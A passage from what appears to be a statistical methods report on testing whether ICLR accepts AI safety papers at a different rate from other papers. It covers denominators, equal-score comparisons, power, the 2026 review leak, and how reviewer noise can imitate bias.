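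Suppose ICLR 2026 received 1,500 safety papers and accepted 375 of them. Safety papers would make up 7.7% of the 19,525 submissions and 7.0% of the 5,355 acceptances, so their relative rate would be 0.91. The acceptance rates would be 25.0% for safety papers and 27.6% for the rest, a raw gap of −2.6 percentage points.

The safety share of acceptances and the safety share of submissions must use the same definition of a safety paper, the same labelling method and the same set of submissions. This is easy to get wrong because the two shares often come from different sources. For example, the 2026 classification of accepted papers found that safety papers made up 8.3% of that year's acceptances at ICLR and ICML. According to a forum post, the research area that includes safety made up 7.7% of ICLR submissions. The ratio of these figures, 1.08, can't show whether safety papers have an advantage,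 because the figures count different things. The first covers two conferences and counts papers that a language model selected by their content, while the second covers one conference and counts papers by the area their authors chose.

Labeling every submission is usually better than estimating the safety share in the formula from a random sample. With 2,000 sampled submissions, a share of 7.7% would be uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points either way. That is 15% of the share itself, and it would make the acceptance rate for safety papers uncertain by about four points. A language model can label all 19,525 abstracts, which avoids this sampling error.

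### Which submissions to count

For ICLR 2026, the choice of denominator changes the overall acceptance rate by more than 11 points.

| Papers in the denominator | Number | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All valid submissions | 19,525 | 27.4% |
| "Effective submissions" | 18,790 | 28.5% |
| Papers that reached a decision | 13,763 | 38.9% |

The first and last rows use the 5,355 acceptances in ICLR's retrospective. The fact sheet from ICLR (2026) has 5,357, a difference too small to matter. The middle row uses Xu and colleagues' definition, which counts accepted papers, rejected papers, and withdrawn papers that had at least three reviews, but leaves out papers that disappeared before reviewing was complete.

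Withdrawals can distort the comparison. Suppose ICLR receives 1,500 safety submissions and accepts 411, or 27.4%, which is exactly the average. Suppose also that the organisers desk-reject 60 and the authors withdraw 450, somewhat more than the usual quarter. Of the 990 papers that receive a decision, 41.5% are accepted, compared with 38.9% for the whole conference. The tester would find no gap among all submissions, but an advantage of more than two and a half points among papers with a decision, only because safety authors withdrew more often.

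The choice of denominator also affects comparisons over time. By Paper Copilot's counts, ICLR's acceptance rate among all submissions rose only from 30.9% in 2024 to 31.7% in 2025. Among papers with a decision, it rose from 39.7% to 43.0%, because authors withdrew a larger share of their papers in 2025.

Xu and colleagues' definition is probably the best main measure. Papers withdrawn in 2026 had an average score of 3.4, compared with 4.0 for rejected papers and 5.4 for accepted ones. Most of the withdrawn papers would have been rejected, and leaving them out would inflate the acceptance rate of any subject whose authors give up early. The tester can report desk rejections separately but should still publish all three rates, because a gap that appears under only one of them needs an explanation.

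Sources can also differ on which papers count as accepted. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives ICLR's 2017 acceptance rate as 50.1%, while Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* lists 198 acceptances among 490 submissions, or 40.4%. The difference matches a separate group of 47 papers, which ICLR apparently rejected from the main conference but invited to its workshop track. If safety papers received workshop invitations unusually often, counting these as acceptances would hide a disadvantage at the main conference.

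A paper's status can change after the decision. Paper Copilot's categories for 2025 add up to 83 more than its total because they count papers twice if authors withdrew them after a decision. The tester should record the download date and count each of these papers once, under its original decision.

### Acceptance rates for ICLR's safety-containing area

Programme chairs sometimes announce acceptance rates by area at a conference's opening session, according to Wang and colleagues, but ICLR does not publish them routinely. Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish these rates after every round of reviewing, broken down by reviewer score. They argue that ICLR could start immediately because its reviews are already public.

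The only published acceptance rate for the research area that includes safety appears to be for ICLR 2024, when the area was labelled "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which counted withdrawn papers as rejected, reports that ICLR accepted 30% of papers in the area. Overall, ICLR accepted 2,235 of 7,158 papers, or 31.2%, so the area's relative acceptance rate was about 0.96.

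*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports 535 papers in the area that year. With so few papers, chance alone could move the acceptance rate by about four points either way, so the result is consistent with anything from a five-point disadvantage to an advantage of nearly three points. But Xu and colleagues list the same 2024 label among the three with the most extreme disadvantages, which is hard to reconcile with a rate so close to the average. A recount from OpenReview could resolve the conflict, but it would still cover the whole area, not just its safety papers.

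Zhang and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare ICLR submissions two at a time and pick the better one. They combined three million of these comparisons into a ranking and selected as many of the top papers as ICLR had accepted. This selection included 51% of papers in the societal area, whereas human reviewers and area chairs had accepted 30%. The model's choices might seem to provide the independent evidence of quality needed to measure the equal-merit gap.

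This result can't show that ICLR's reviewers are biased against the area, because the model has strong biases of its own. It accepted only 12% of papers on learning theory, while ICLR accepted 50%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it favours papers with visible practical uses and handles difficult mathematics poorly. Its choices still had some value, since the papers it accepted had on average about as many citations as the ones ICLR accepted (20.0 and 19.4).

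Nobody appears to have published the area's acceptance rate for 2025 or 2026. For 2026, a user called root counted 1,512 submissions in the area, or 7.69% of the 19,658 analysed, in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post written before the decisions. The percentage is calculated correctly, but the count is unconfirmed. The Hugging Face copy of the 2026 submissions can't be used to check it because it doesn't include primary areas. The post is careless elsewhere, putting the number of reviewers at about 100,000 when ICLR's fact sheet lists 21,674.

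If the count of 1,512 submissions is right, only the number accepted is needed to calculate the area's acceptance rate. At its average rate of 27.4%, ICLR would have accepted about 415 of these papers. Chance could easily produce any total from about 380 to 450. A total of 350 would mean an acceptance rate of 23%, which would be hard to explain by chance.

### A count that includes rejected safety papers

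The acceptance rate for a research area is only a substitute for the rate for safety papers themselves, which can be filed under other areas. Nobody appears to have calculated the rate for safety papers, but ICLR's data allow it. A tester would take every submission from 2024 to 2026, use a copy of the abstract made before the decision to judge whether the paper is about safety, and record whether it was accepted, rejected, desk-rejected or withdrawn. The 2024 abstracts need special care because the public versions of accepted papers date from after the decision.

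From those records the tester would work out the acceptance rate for safety papers and for other papers in each year, then the raw gap and its margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m )

Here a is the acceptance rate for the n safety papers, and b is the rate for the m other papers. In the earlier example, with 375 acceptances from 1,500 safety papers, the gap is −2.6 points and the margin is 2.3 points. The data are consistent with a true gap between about −5 points and just below zero.

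It is best to calculate the gap in acceptance rates within each year and then average the yearly gaps, giving more weight to years with more safety papers. Pooling the years would create a false gap, because safety's share of submissions has probably grown while ICLR's acceptance rate has fallen. Suppose 700 of the 2025 submissions and 1,600 of the 2026 submissions were safety papers, and ICLR accepted them at the average rate in both years. The pooled data would still show safety papers about 0.3 percentage points behind, which is a small error but easy to avoid.

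### What earlier studies of topics found

Two older studies compared acceptance across topics at ICLR using both accepted and rejected papers. Neither looked for safety papers as a group, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Wang and colleagues studied the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020. They grouped the papers into 99 clusters, some broad and some narrow, based on the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords, giving rarer words more weight. The overall acceptance rate was 26.5%, but cluster rates ranged from 10.53% for one on few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) to 53.33% for one on black-box adversarial attacks, which fool a model without access to its inner workings. Many definitions of AI safety would include research on these attacks.

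So the topic closest to safety had the highest acceptance rate, the opposite of what we'd expect if conferences accepted safety papers less often. Wang and colleagues called the differences between clusters significant, but reported no statistical test and did not give the sizes of these two clusters.

The highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, requires a cluster of at least 15 papers, with 8 accepted, and the lowest, 10.53%, requires at least 19 papers, with 2 accepted. Larger clusters could give the same rates, for example with 16 of 30 papers accepted. In a cluster of 15 papers, each acceptance moves the rate by almost seven points. If every paper has a 26.5% chance of acceptance, 8 or more of 15 will be accepted about 2.5% of the time, so we should expect about one such result among 40 clusters of this size. The lowest rate is even less surprising, since 2 or fewer acceptances among 19 papers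 would happen about 9% of the time.

When a few thousand papers are divided into many small groups, as they were here, the highest and lowest acceptance rates will nearly always look dramatic. They will also nearly always come from small groups, where chance affects the rate most. The cluster on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, had a rate of 20.18%, so it must have contained at least 109 papers. That rate was much closer to the average, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

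The result for adversarial attacks may not have been luck. If the cluster had 30 papers and ICLR accepted 16, the probability of getting that result by chance falls to about 0.2%, which would be fairly unusual even among 99 clusters. To settle this, Wang and colleagues would have needed to report the cluster sizes and correct for the number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues later did so in a study of 146 topics, and some differences remained after the correction.

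González-Márquez and Kobak took the opposite view after studying 24,445 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2024. They plotted each abstract as a dot on a two-dimensional map, with similar abstracts close together, and coloured the dots by decision and by average score. They saw no systematic differences between subfields and suggested that ICLR's decisions "were not biased towards certain topics".

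They judged this by eye, which can rule out only large differences. In a part of the map with 200 papers, acceptance rates of 28% and 23% differ by only ten accepted papers (56 versus 46), and few people could see ten missing dots in a crowded picture. The map also combines eight years in which ICLR's overall acceptance rate varied, so a subject that was popular in a year with a high acceptance rate could look favoured. Alignment papers were too rare in most of those years to form a visible region.

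Their dataset is open, though, and could be used for a numerical test. It has 870 papers on adversarial attacks and robustness to them, and 177 on interpretability. A tester would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about four percentage points in acceptance rate for the first group, but the gap would have to be nine or ten points for the second.

### How small a gap the data can reveal

Before starting, the tester should work out which gaps the data could reveal, because a study that is too small will often find nothing even when safety papers are at a real disadvantage. The usual standard is 80% power. This means that if the true gap is as large as stated, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, using the conventional threshold under which chance alone produces a false alarm 5% of the time. The smallest gap that meets this standard is approximately

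detectable gap = 2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) )

where p is the overall acceptance rate, and n and m are again the numbers of safety papers and other papers. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. With an acceptance rate of 28% and 18,000 other papers, the results are as follows.

| Safety submissions | Detectable gap | Acceptance rate for safety papers at that gap |
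|---|---|---|
| 33 | 22 points | 6% |
| 100 | 13 points | 15% |
| 300 | 7 points | 21% |
| 535 | 5.5 points | 22.5% |
| 1,500 | 3.4 points | 24.6% |

One year of ICLR at its current size is therefore enough to detect a moderate disadvantage for safety papers as a whole. If safety papers' share of submissions is similar to their share of acceptances, combining 2024 to 2026 might give about 2,600 of them, enough to detect a gap of about 2.6 points. A gap of one point is too small to detect, since that would take about 16,000 safety papers.

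Labelling errors raise these figures. If only 80% of the safety labels are correct, the true gap among 1,500 labelled papers would have to be about 4.2 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

The study is unlikely to detect a disadvantage in the subfields where people most expect one. The nine accepted papers on control in the 2026 classification would correspond to about 33 submissions at an acceptance rate of 27.4%. With that many submissions, the study could reliably detect a disadvantage only if conferences accepted as few as 6% or 7% of control papers, compared with 28% of others. If the true rate were 18%, which would still be a serious disadvantage, the study would probably find no significant difference. The 34 accepted papers on scheming and deception would correspond to about 124 submissions, enough to detect a gap of 11 percentage points, but only some of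 those submissions went to ICLR.

Testing every subfield separately brings back the problem with Wang and colleagues' clusters. If a tester checks all 17 safety subfields at the 5% threshold and none has a real gap, there is a 58% chance that at least one will appear to have a gap. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.3% for each subfield. This makes the smallest detectable gap in each subfield about a third larger. For the control subfield it would be 30 points, which is more than the acceptance rate itself. The tester would do better to choose one or two broader groups in advance, such as all conceptual and theoretical safety work, and report only the numbers of submitted and accepted papers for the smaller subfields.

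## Comparing papers that received the same reviewer scores

The raw gap in acceptance rates between safety papers and other papers reflects both reviewers' scores and area chairs' decisions. Comparing papers with the same scores isolates the effect of the area chairs' decisions. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for safety papers. The closest study is by Xu and colleagues, who compared papers with equal scores across research topics at ICLR.

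### Score bands and regression

The simplest method sorts one year's papers into bands by mean reviewer score and compares acceptance rates within each band. Suppose a conference decides on 1,500 safety papers and 17,000 others, with these results:

| Mean score | Safety papers | Safety papers accepted | Acceptance rate, safety | Acceptance rate, other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 600 | 12 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
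| 4 to 5 | 450 | 99 | 22% | 26% | −4 points |
| 5 to 6 | 300 | 186 | 62% | 68% | −6 points |
| 6 and above | 150 | 141 | 94% | 96% | −2 points |

Area chairs accepted 438 of the 1,500 safety papers, or 29.2%. They would have accepted 477 at the rates for other papers with the same scores, so the same-score gap, averaged over the safety papers, is −2.6 percentage points. If the conference accepted 30% of the other papers overall, the raw gap is only −0.8 points. In this example, safety papers received better scores than other papers, which raised their expected acceptance rate by 1.8 points and would hide most of the same-score gap from a tester who compared only overall acceptance rates.

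The comparison is also more precise than the raw one, because scores explain much of which papers get in. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, and the smallest gap that the study would detect four times out of five is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.4 for the raw gap. These figures rest on the assumption that decisions are independent, which isn't quite true. One area chair handles about 14 papers, often on related subjects, so a strict chair can reject several safety papers. If decisions by the same chair have a correlation of 0.05, and each chair's papers are all on safety, the margin grows by nearly 30%.

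Because these bands are wide, safety papers in the band from 4 to 5 might mostly score near 4, which would explain a lower acceptance rate. The problem is worst in the middle of the scale, where small differences in score matter most. *Bias at the Borderline* examined ICLR papers within half a standard deviation of the score at which half are accepted, and the acceptance rate still rose from about 12% at the bottom of that range to 86% at the top. Narrower bands solve this problem but leave few safety papers in each.

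Logistic regression avoids the choice of bands by fitting a curve through all the scores:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = f(score, year) + β × safety

Here p is a paper's probability of acceptance, f is a curve fitted separately for each year, and safety is 1 for safety papers and 0 for others. The coefficient β measures how much being a safety paper changes the odds of acceptance at a given score. If β is −0.2, the odds fall by 18%, which lowers a 50% chance of acceptance to 45% but a 10% chance only to 8.3%. The tester should therefore convert β into an average difference in percentage points over the actual safety papers, to compare with the result from the bands.

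Two papers with the same mean score may have quite different reviews. In 2024 and 2025, ICLR reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a mean of 5 could come from four reviewers who all gave a 5, or from scores of 3, 3, 6 and 8. An area chair may well see more promise in the paper with mixed scores. If safety papers divide reviewers more than others do, the regression should include the spread of scores as well as the mean.

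The same-score comparison should include only papers that reached a decision, with withdrawal rates at each score reported beside it. Counting papers that authors withdrew after full reviews made sense for overall acceptance rates, but no area chair rejected those papers. Including them here would make chairs look harsh on any subject whose authors withdraw more readily.

This test can miss harsh reviewing, so the tester should always report the difference in mean scores too. However, that difference could also reflect weaker papers.

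### Differences between topics at ICLR

Xu and colleagues studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Their main comparison covered 146 overlapping topics with at least 250 papers each. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing 3D scenes from images. The overall rate was 30.4%.

They then tested whether each topic's acceptance rate differed from the overall rate. With 146 tests at the 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about seven significant results, and they found 59. They applied three corrections for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, left 49 topics. A stricter version, which remains valid however the topics overlap, left 31. The Holm method, which limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, left 19. The topics that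 passed all three included medical imaging and graph contrastive learning, which had low acceptance rates, and robot manipulation, which had a high one. So some subjects do have different acceptance rates at ICLR, contrary to what González-Márquez and Kobak concluded from looking at their map.

These gaps don't account for reviewer scores. To compare papers with similar scores, Xu and colleagues selected papers within 0.125 points of five score levels and kept every topic with at least 50 papers at that level. They then compared the five topics with the highest acceptance rates to the five with the lowest.

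| Score | Topics | Overall acceptance rate | Highest five topics | Lowest five topics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 76 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% | – |
| 4.5 | 62 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% | 8.0 |
| 5.0 | 55 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% | 8.0 |
| 5.5 | 40 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% | 2.9 |
| 6.0 | 36 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% | 1.8 |

They also ran joint tests of whether knowing all of a paper's topics improves a prediction of its acceptance based on score and year. In the first version it did (p = 0.005), but papers with several topics appeared several times in the data, and accounting for that raised the p-value to 0.018. A stricter version used each paper once and allowed the relationship between score and acceptance to be curved and to differ by year. The result was still significant (p = 0.028), and it remained so when they also accounted for reviewers' disagreement, their stated confidence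 and their separate marks for parts of the paper.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a score of 5 does not mean the same thing across ICLR, either because reviewers in different fields use the scale differently or because area chairs rely on information that the scores leave out. They do not claim that papers with equal scores are equally good, or that a difference between topics is unfair. The data are observational and come from one conference.

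None of the individually discussed topics is about alignment, red-teaming or deception. The closest is hallucination mitigation, which many definitions of safety exclude. ICLR accepted 41.0% of the 39 papers on hallucination mitigation in 2025 and 28.7% of the 108 in 2026. The 2026 rate almost equals that year's overall rate of 28.5%, and the 2025 rate is based on so few papers that chance could move it by 15 points either way.

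Safety is a fast-growing subject, and such subjects may be accepted more often than others with similar scores. Xu and colleagues compared ten emerging topics, such as language model agents, with ten established ones that were shrinking or growing slowly. In 2026 the average acceptance rate was 32.5% for the emerging topics and 24.6% for the established ones, although their typical scores were nearly the same (4.29 and 4.22). If area chairs favour new subjects, safety papers might be accepted more often than the average paper with the same score, but less often than papers on other new subjects. Comparing safety with topics that grew at a similar rate could test this.

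### Why the topics differ

Xu and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the differences and found little support for any of them. If reviewers are stricter on some topics because they are more expert, topics that need a higher score for acceptance should have more confident reviewers, but the correlation was −0.10 (p = 0.63). If fast-growing areas attract weak papers, their acceptance rates should fall fastest, but the correlation between growth and the change in acceptance rate was −0.05 (p = 0.86). Promotional language in titles was also unrelated to acceptance.

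Either explanation could be partly true without the first two tests detecting it. The appendix describes the expertise test as covering 278 topics, but a correlation of −0.10 among 278 topics would have a p-value of about 0.09. The reported p-value fits about 25 areas, and with so few, only a correlation stronger than about 0.40 would be significant. The p-value in the growth test fits about 14 areas, which would require a correlation stronger than 0.53.

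Another explanation is that communities use the scale differently. Xu and colleagues rescaled the scores within each area to remove these differences and report that 79% of the gap between areas remained. But rescaling also removes any real difference in quality between areas from the scores, so it is hard to say what the remaining 79% consists of.

They also considered whether area chairs give more weight to a paper's contribution in new fields and to its soundness in mature ones. In areas where papers needed higher overall scores, they also needed higher scores for both soundness (3.48 versus 3.31) and contribution (3.52 versus 3.29). This is evidence against a simple trade-off between the two. Chairs may still have had good reasons for their decisions, because a chair may notice a fault that the scores don't reflect.

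Reviewer assignment may affect which papers are accepted. According to Xu and colleagues, the chairs of ACL 2023, a language processing conference, matched reviewers to each paper's type of contribution, and the gap in acceptance between mainstream and other work disappeared. But better-matched reviewers may have given higher scores, so this is weak evidence about how area chairs treat papers with equal scores.

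### How much of the difference is real

The eightfold ratio compares the most extreme topics out of 55 or more, so chance inflates it, as it does for Wang and colleagues' clusters. At a score of 5.0, the topics in the highest and lowest groups had about 78 papers each on average. If all 55 topics were that size and had the same true acceptance rate of 29.6%, chance would still put the highest five about 18 percentage points above the lowest five. The observed difference was 46 points, so chance explains a good part of it but not all.

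Much of the rest may come from combining six years of raw scores. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, accepted papers averaged 6.44 in 2024 and rejected papers averaged 4.73. In 2026 the averages were about 5.4 and 4.0. A score of 5.0 was therefore close to the average for rejected papers in 2024, but closer to the average for accepted papers in 2026.

Suppose that area chairs accept 10% of papers scoring 5.0 in earlier years and 50% in 2026, regardless of subject. If 80% of a topic's papers with this score are from 2026, its combined acceptance rate will be 42%. If only 20% are from 2026, the rate will be 18%. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the years in which the papers were submitted. Real topics also differ widely in timing. The number of papers on test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation when it answers, rose from 34 in 2025 to 323 in 2026,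 while the number on generative adversarial networks went from 76 to 78.

Safety research has grown very quickly, so most safety submissions come from recent years, when lower scores were enough for acceptance. A table that combined the years would therefore make area chairs look generous to safety papers even if they were strict with them every year.

The same problem might explain why Xu and colleagues list the societal area among the three with the most extreme disadvantages, even though its acceptance rate is near average. All three areas existed only in 2024. If the disadvantage refers to acceptance at a given score, and the comparison areas include papers from 2026, then any area confined to 2024 would appear disadvantaged because of the year rather than its topic. That would fit with the other two areas, general machine learning and a category for representation learning and computer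 vision, having little else in common with the societal one.

The figures for 2026 alone avoid this problem and are far less dramatic. At a score of about 5.0, Xu and colleagues ranked 47 topics by acceptance rate. The gap between the topic at the 90th percentile and the one at the 10th was 15.3 points, and the median difference between two topics was 6.2 points. How much of this would chance produce? If each topic has n papers and a true acceptance rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the observed rates is

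√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 2.56 times as large. With 80 papers per topic, the standard deviation is 5.6 points and the gap is 14.3 points. The median difference between two topics would be 5.3 points. Nearly all of the observed spread could therefore be chance.

The answer depends on how large the topics are:

| Papers per topic at this score | Spread expected from chance | Real spread needed to reach 15.3 points |
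|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.1 points | none |
| 80 | 14.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 12.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 200 | 9.1 points | 12.3 points |

The last column is smaller than one might expect because the squares of independent standard deviations add, so 14.3 and 5.4 combine to give 15.3. With 80 papers per topic, the true rates would have a standard deviation of only about two points.

The stricter joint test leads to a similar estimate. It compares a statistic of 180.4 with the value of 146 that we'd expect on average if topics made no difference. The excess of about 34 relates roughly to the size of topic effects as follows:

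excess ≈ number of topics × papers per topic × v × d²

Here d is the typical effect of a topic on the log odds of acceptance, and v is the average of p(1 − p). Most papers have scores that make acceptance or rejection nearly certain, so v is probably about 0.1. If each of the 146 topics has the minimum of 250 papers, d is about 0.10. That would change a 50% chance of acceptance by about 2.4 percentage points, and by less if the topics are larger. This estimate is rough because topics overlap, but it is hard to reconcile with typical effects of 10 or 20 points.

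So topic probably affects acceptance at equal scores, typically by a few percentage points. If effects across topics have a standard deviation of two points, roughly one topic in ten would have a true gap of −2.6 points or worse. The gap in the first example would then be real but not unique to safety. A tester should calculate the same-score gap for many other topics of similar size and see where safety falls among them.

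### Scores from ICLR 2026

The year with the most data is also the least typical, because of the OpenReview leak. ICLR learned of the flaw on 27 November 2025, though some people may have known about it since 11 November. Within hours of ICLR learning of it, details of more than 10,000 papers were circulating online, which the organisers put at 45% of the conference. One person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers, and outsiders offered reviewers bribes.

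Pressure could have influenced any score changed after that date, so the organisers reset the scores to what they were at the start of the discussion. The new area chairs could still read the comments that authors and reviewers had posted, and could consult two colleagues on difficult cases.

The 2026 scores therefore leave out any changes that reviewers made after reading the authors' replies. *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such replies shift scores, within limits that depend on the initial reviews.

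The reset directly affects the same-score gap. Suppose a paper starts at 4.5 and its authors answer every criticism. In 2025 its reviewers might have raised it to 5.5, and an area chair who accepted it would have been following the scores. In 2026 its recorded score stays at 4.5, so the same decision looks generous. If safety authors write more convincing replies than others, area chairs will appear to favour safety papers in the 2026 data, even though they made the same decisions they would have made in 2025. If safety authors write less convincing replies, area chairs will appear to disfavour safety papers.

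ICLR found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in other years, but that check covered the whole conference and could easily miss a shift of a few points in one subject. A tester should report 2026 separately. Using scores saved before the discussion, where they exist, would make earlier years more comparable with 2026. The reset may also explain part of the fall in the score needed for acceptance. Xu and colleagues found that this score fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points from 2024 to 2026 in the 14 areas they could follow, and suggested a larger reviewer pool, different submissions and changing policy as possible causes.

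The reset does make the 2026 scores a better measure of how much reviewers agree when they judge a paper separately, because reviewers gave those scores before they could influence each other in discussion.

### How noisy scores imitate bias

Papers with the same reviewer scores can differ in quality, because a paper's scores depend partly on which reviewers it gets. Safety papers may therefore be accepted at a different rate from other papers with the same scores, even if everyone has behaved fairly.

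For example, in the worse-papers scenario described earlier, 20% of safety papers and 40% of other papers are strong. The same-score gap is zero only because area chairs look at nothing except the scores. Suppose instead that they read the papers and can partly tell strong ones from weak ones. Among papers with high scores, they accept 70% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones. Among papers with low scores, they accept 16% of the strong ones and 8% of the weak ones. They apply these rates to every subject.

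Of 1,000 ordinary papers, 240 strong and 120 weak ones get high scores, and area chairs accept 216 of these 360, or 60%. Of 1,000 safety papers, 120 strong and 160 weak ones get high scores, and chairs accept 148 of these 280, or 53%. Among low-scoring papers, chairs accept 10% of ordinary papers and 8.9% of safety papers. Averaged over the safety papers, the acceptance rate is 2.8 percentage points lower than for ordinary papers with the same scores, even though no reviewer or area chair treats a safety paper differently from an equally good paper on another subject.

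In the earlier scenario, where safety papers are as good as others but reviewers underrate the strong safety papers, these same area chairs would produce a same-score gap of only −0.3 points. A tester would therefore miss the reviewers' prejudice, and would also mistake fair treatment for bias.

The size of this effect depends on how reliable scores are. If two reviewers' scores for the same paper have a correlation of r, the reliability of the mean of k reviews is

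reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

ICLR papers had an average of 3.7 reviews, and González-Márquez and Kobak calculated a correlation of 0.40 between reviewers' scores for the same paper. The reliability of a paper's mean score is then (3.7 × 0.40) / (1 + 2.7 × 0.40) = 1.48 / 2.08, or about 0.71. Roughly 71% of the variation in mean scores reflects lasting differences between papers, and the other 29% reflects chance in which reviewers a paper got.

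The best estimate of a paper's quality therefore lies between its own score and the average for its group. Suppose other papers average 4.5 and safety papers average 4.0, and that this half-point difference is real. For an ordinary paper with a score of 5.0, the estimate is 4.5 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 4.86. For a safety paper with the same score it is 4.0 + 0.71 × 1.0, or 4.71, because a high score from a weaker group is more likely to be partly luck. The difference between them is

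(1 − 0.71) × 0.5 ≈ 0.14 points

A difference in quality between papers with the same scores affects acceptance only to the extent that area chairs can see quality the scores miss. In Xu and colleagues' table, acceptance rises by about 18 percentage points between scores of 5.0 and 5.5. If chairs saw true quality perfectly and responded to it as strongly as acceptance tracks scores, a quality difference of 0.14 points would lower acceptance of borderline papers by about five percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, but it could easily be as large as the gap the tester hopes to find.

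The direction reverses if safety papers are just as good as other papers but reviewers take half a point off each one. A safety paper with a score of 5.0 would then be about 0.36 points better than an ordinary paper with the same score, and area chairs who noticed would accept it more often. A same-score advantage for safety papers could therefore result from harsh reviewing.

A reliability of 0.71 is probably too high for initial scores. Reviewers' scores can converge during discussion, and combining years with different average scores also makes reviewers appear to agree more. If the correlation between independent reviewers were 0.25, the reliability would be 0.55, and 0.22 points of the half-point difference would remain between papers with equal scores. Reliability measures only agreement, so if every reviewer dislikes safety research to the same degree, their shared dislike counts as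 a lasting feature of the papers.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) examines this problem in an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, where organisers randomly divided reviewers into those who could see authors' names and those who could not. To test for biases, such as one towards famous authors, the analysts ran a logistic regression on the recommendations of reviewers who saw the names, using the mean score from reviewers who did not as a measure of quality. The equation has the same form as the regression for safety papers.

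Stelmakh and colleagues simulated unbiased reviewing in which scores were noisy and one group's papers really were better on average. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time could give them more than half the time, even though the simulation assumed a correlation of 0.6 between reviewers, much higher than the 0.37 in the actual experiment. More papers made the problem worse, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around an estimate that is already wrong. Increasing the sample from 1,500 safety papers to 5,000 would not fix this kind of error.

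They also found far too many false alarms when they gave the test the exact quality of every paper, without noise, but used the wrong shape for the curve linking quality to acceptance. That is a good reason to fit a flexible curve for each year, as Xu and colleagues did in their stricter test.

The problem is somewhat less serious at ICLR, because area chairs see the scores and rely on them, while the WSDM reviewers were judging papers afresh. Stelmakh and colleagues also said that they had not disproved the experiment's findings. They proposed a safer test, which looks at papers where a reviewer who saw the authors' names disagreed with one who didn't. This test doesn't require an estimate of quality. But it needs a group of reviewers who cannot see the feature under study, which is impossible here because anyone who reviews a safety paper learns what it is about.

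A tester can correct for noise by replacing each score with the estimate of quality described above, which moves the score towards its group's average. This correction assumes that the groups' average scores are fair. If reviewers had marked safety papers down, the corrected comparison would count them as weaker papers, and area chairs' decisions to reject them would look justified. So the tester should report the gap both without the correction and with it, using reliabilities of, say, 0.55 and 0.71. A gap of −8 points that only shrinks to −5 after correction is much better evidence of a real gap than a gap of −2 points that disappears.

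### Other stand-ins for quality

ICLR reviewers give each paper an overall score and also rate its soundness, presentation and contribution. These ratings can show what reviewers object to, but they can't reveal a prejudice that affects everything a reviewer writes, because they come from the same people as the overall score. If safety papers do as well as others on soundness but worse on contribution, reviewers find the work competent but doubt its importance, as we'd expect if they consider the risks too speculative. Lower ratings for soundness would suggest problems with the evidence.

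Another approach is to compare how papers with the same scores fare after the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* did this for 10,416 borderline papers to study whether authors' institution, country or gender affected decisions. If area chairs hold one group to a higher standard, they accept only its better papers, so those papers should later do better than other accepted papers with the same scores. The group's rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers with the same scores, because some of them would have met the ordinary standard. The study tested both predictions using citations, two measures of novelty, a measure of how far a paper displaced earlier work, and the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published a rejected paper.

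The study counted a group as facing a higher standard only if its papers were accepted less often at equal scores and also did better later, because either result alone could be misleading. For example, if most safety papers only just pass and many papers on another subject pass easily, the accepted safety papers will do worse on average even when the standard is the same. Looking only at borderline papers reduces this problem. None of the 27 tests gave evidence of a higher standard, even for papers without an author from a leading institution, which area chairs accepted slightly less often at equal scores.

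This method is harder to apply to safety papers than to institutions. Citation habits vary between subjects, so *Bias at the Borderline* compared each paper with others from the same field and year. If a tester compares safety papers only with each other, half will be above the median however good the field is, so the comparison can't show whether they are better than papers on other subjects. Raw citation counts favor fast-growing fields, because more new papers are around to cite the old ones. Safety papers would then appear to do better after acceptance, which the tester could mistake for evidence that they had been held to a higher standard.

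The measures of novelty have a similar flaw. One is how much a paper's text differs from earlier work in its field, and almost any paper will look novel in a field with little earlier work. The measure of displacement requires five years of later citations and was available for only 15% of papers. Most safety papers are too recent for it.

Looking at what later happens to rejected papers seems more promising, because it doesn't require comparing citations across subjects. If ICLR turned down good safety papers, other conferences should often accept them. *Bias at the Borderline* traced about 70% of rejected papers to a later record, and assigned the lowest rank to papers with no later publication. That choice could be unfair to safety papers. A researcher at an AI company or a nonprofit may leave a rejected paper as a preprint or a blog post, while a doctoral student who needs publications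 will keep resubmitting. The safety paper would then rank lowest even though no other conference had rejected it.

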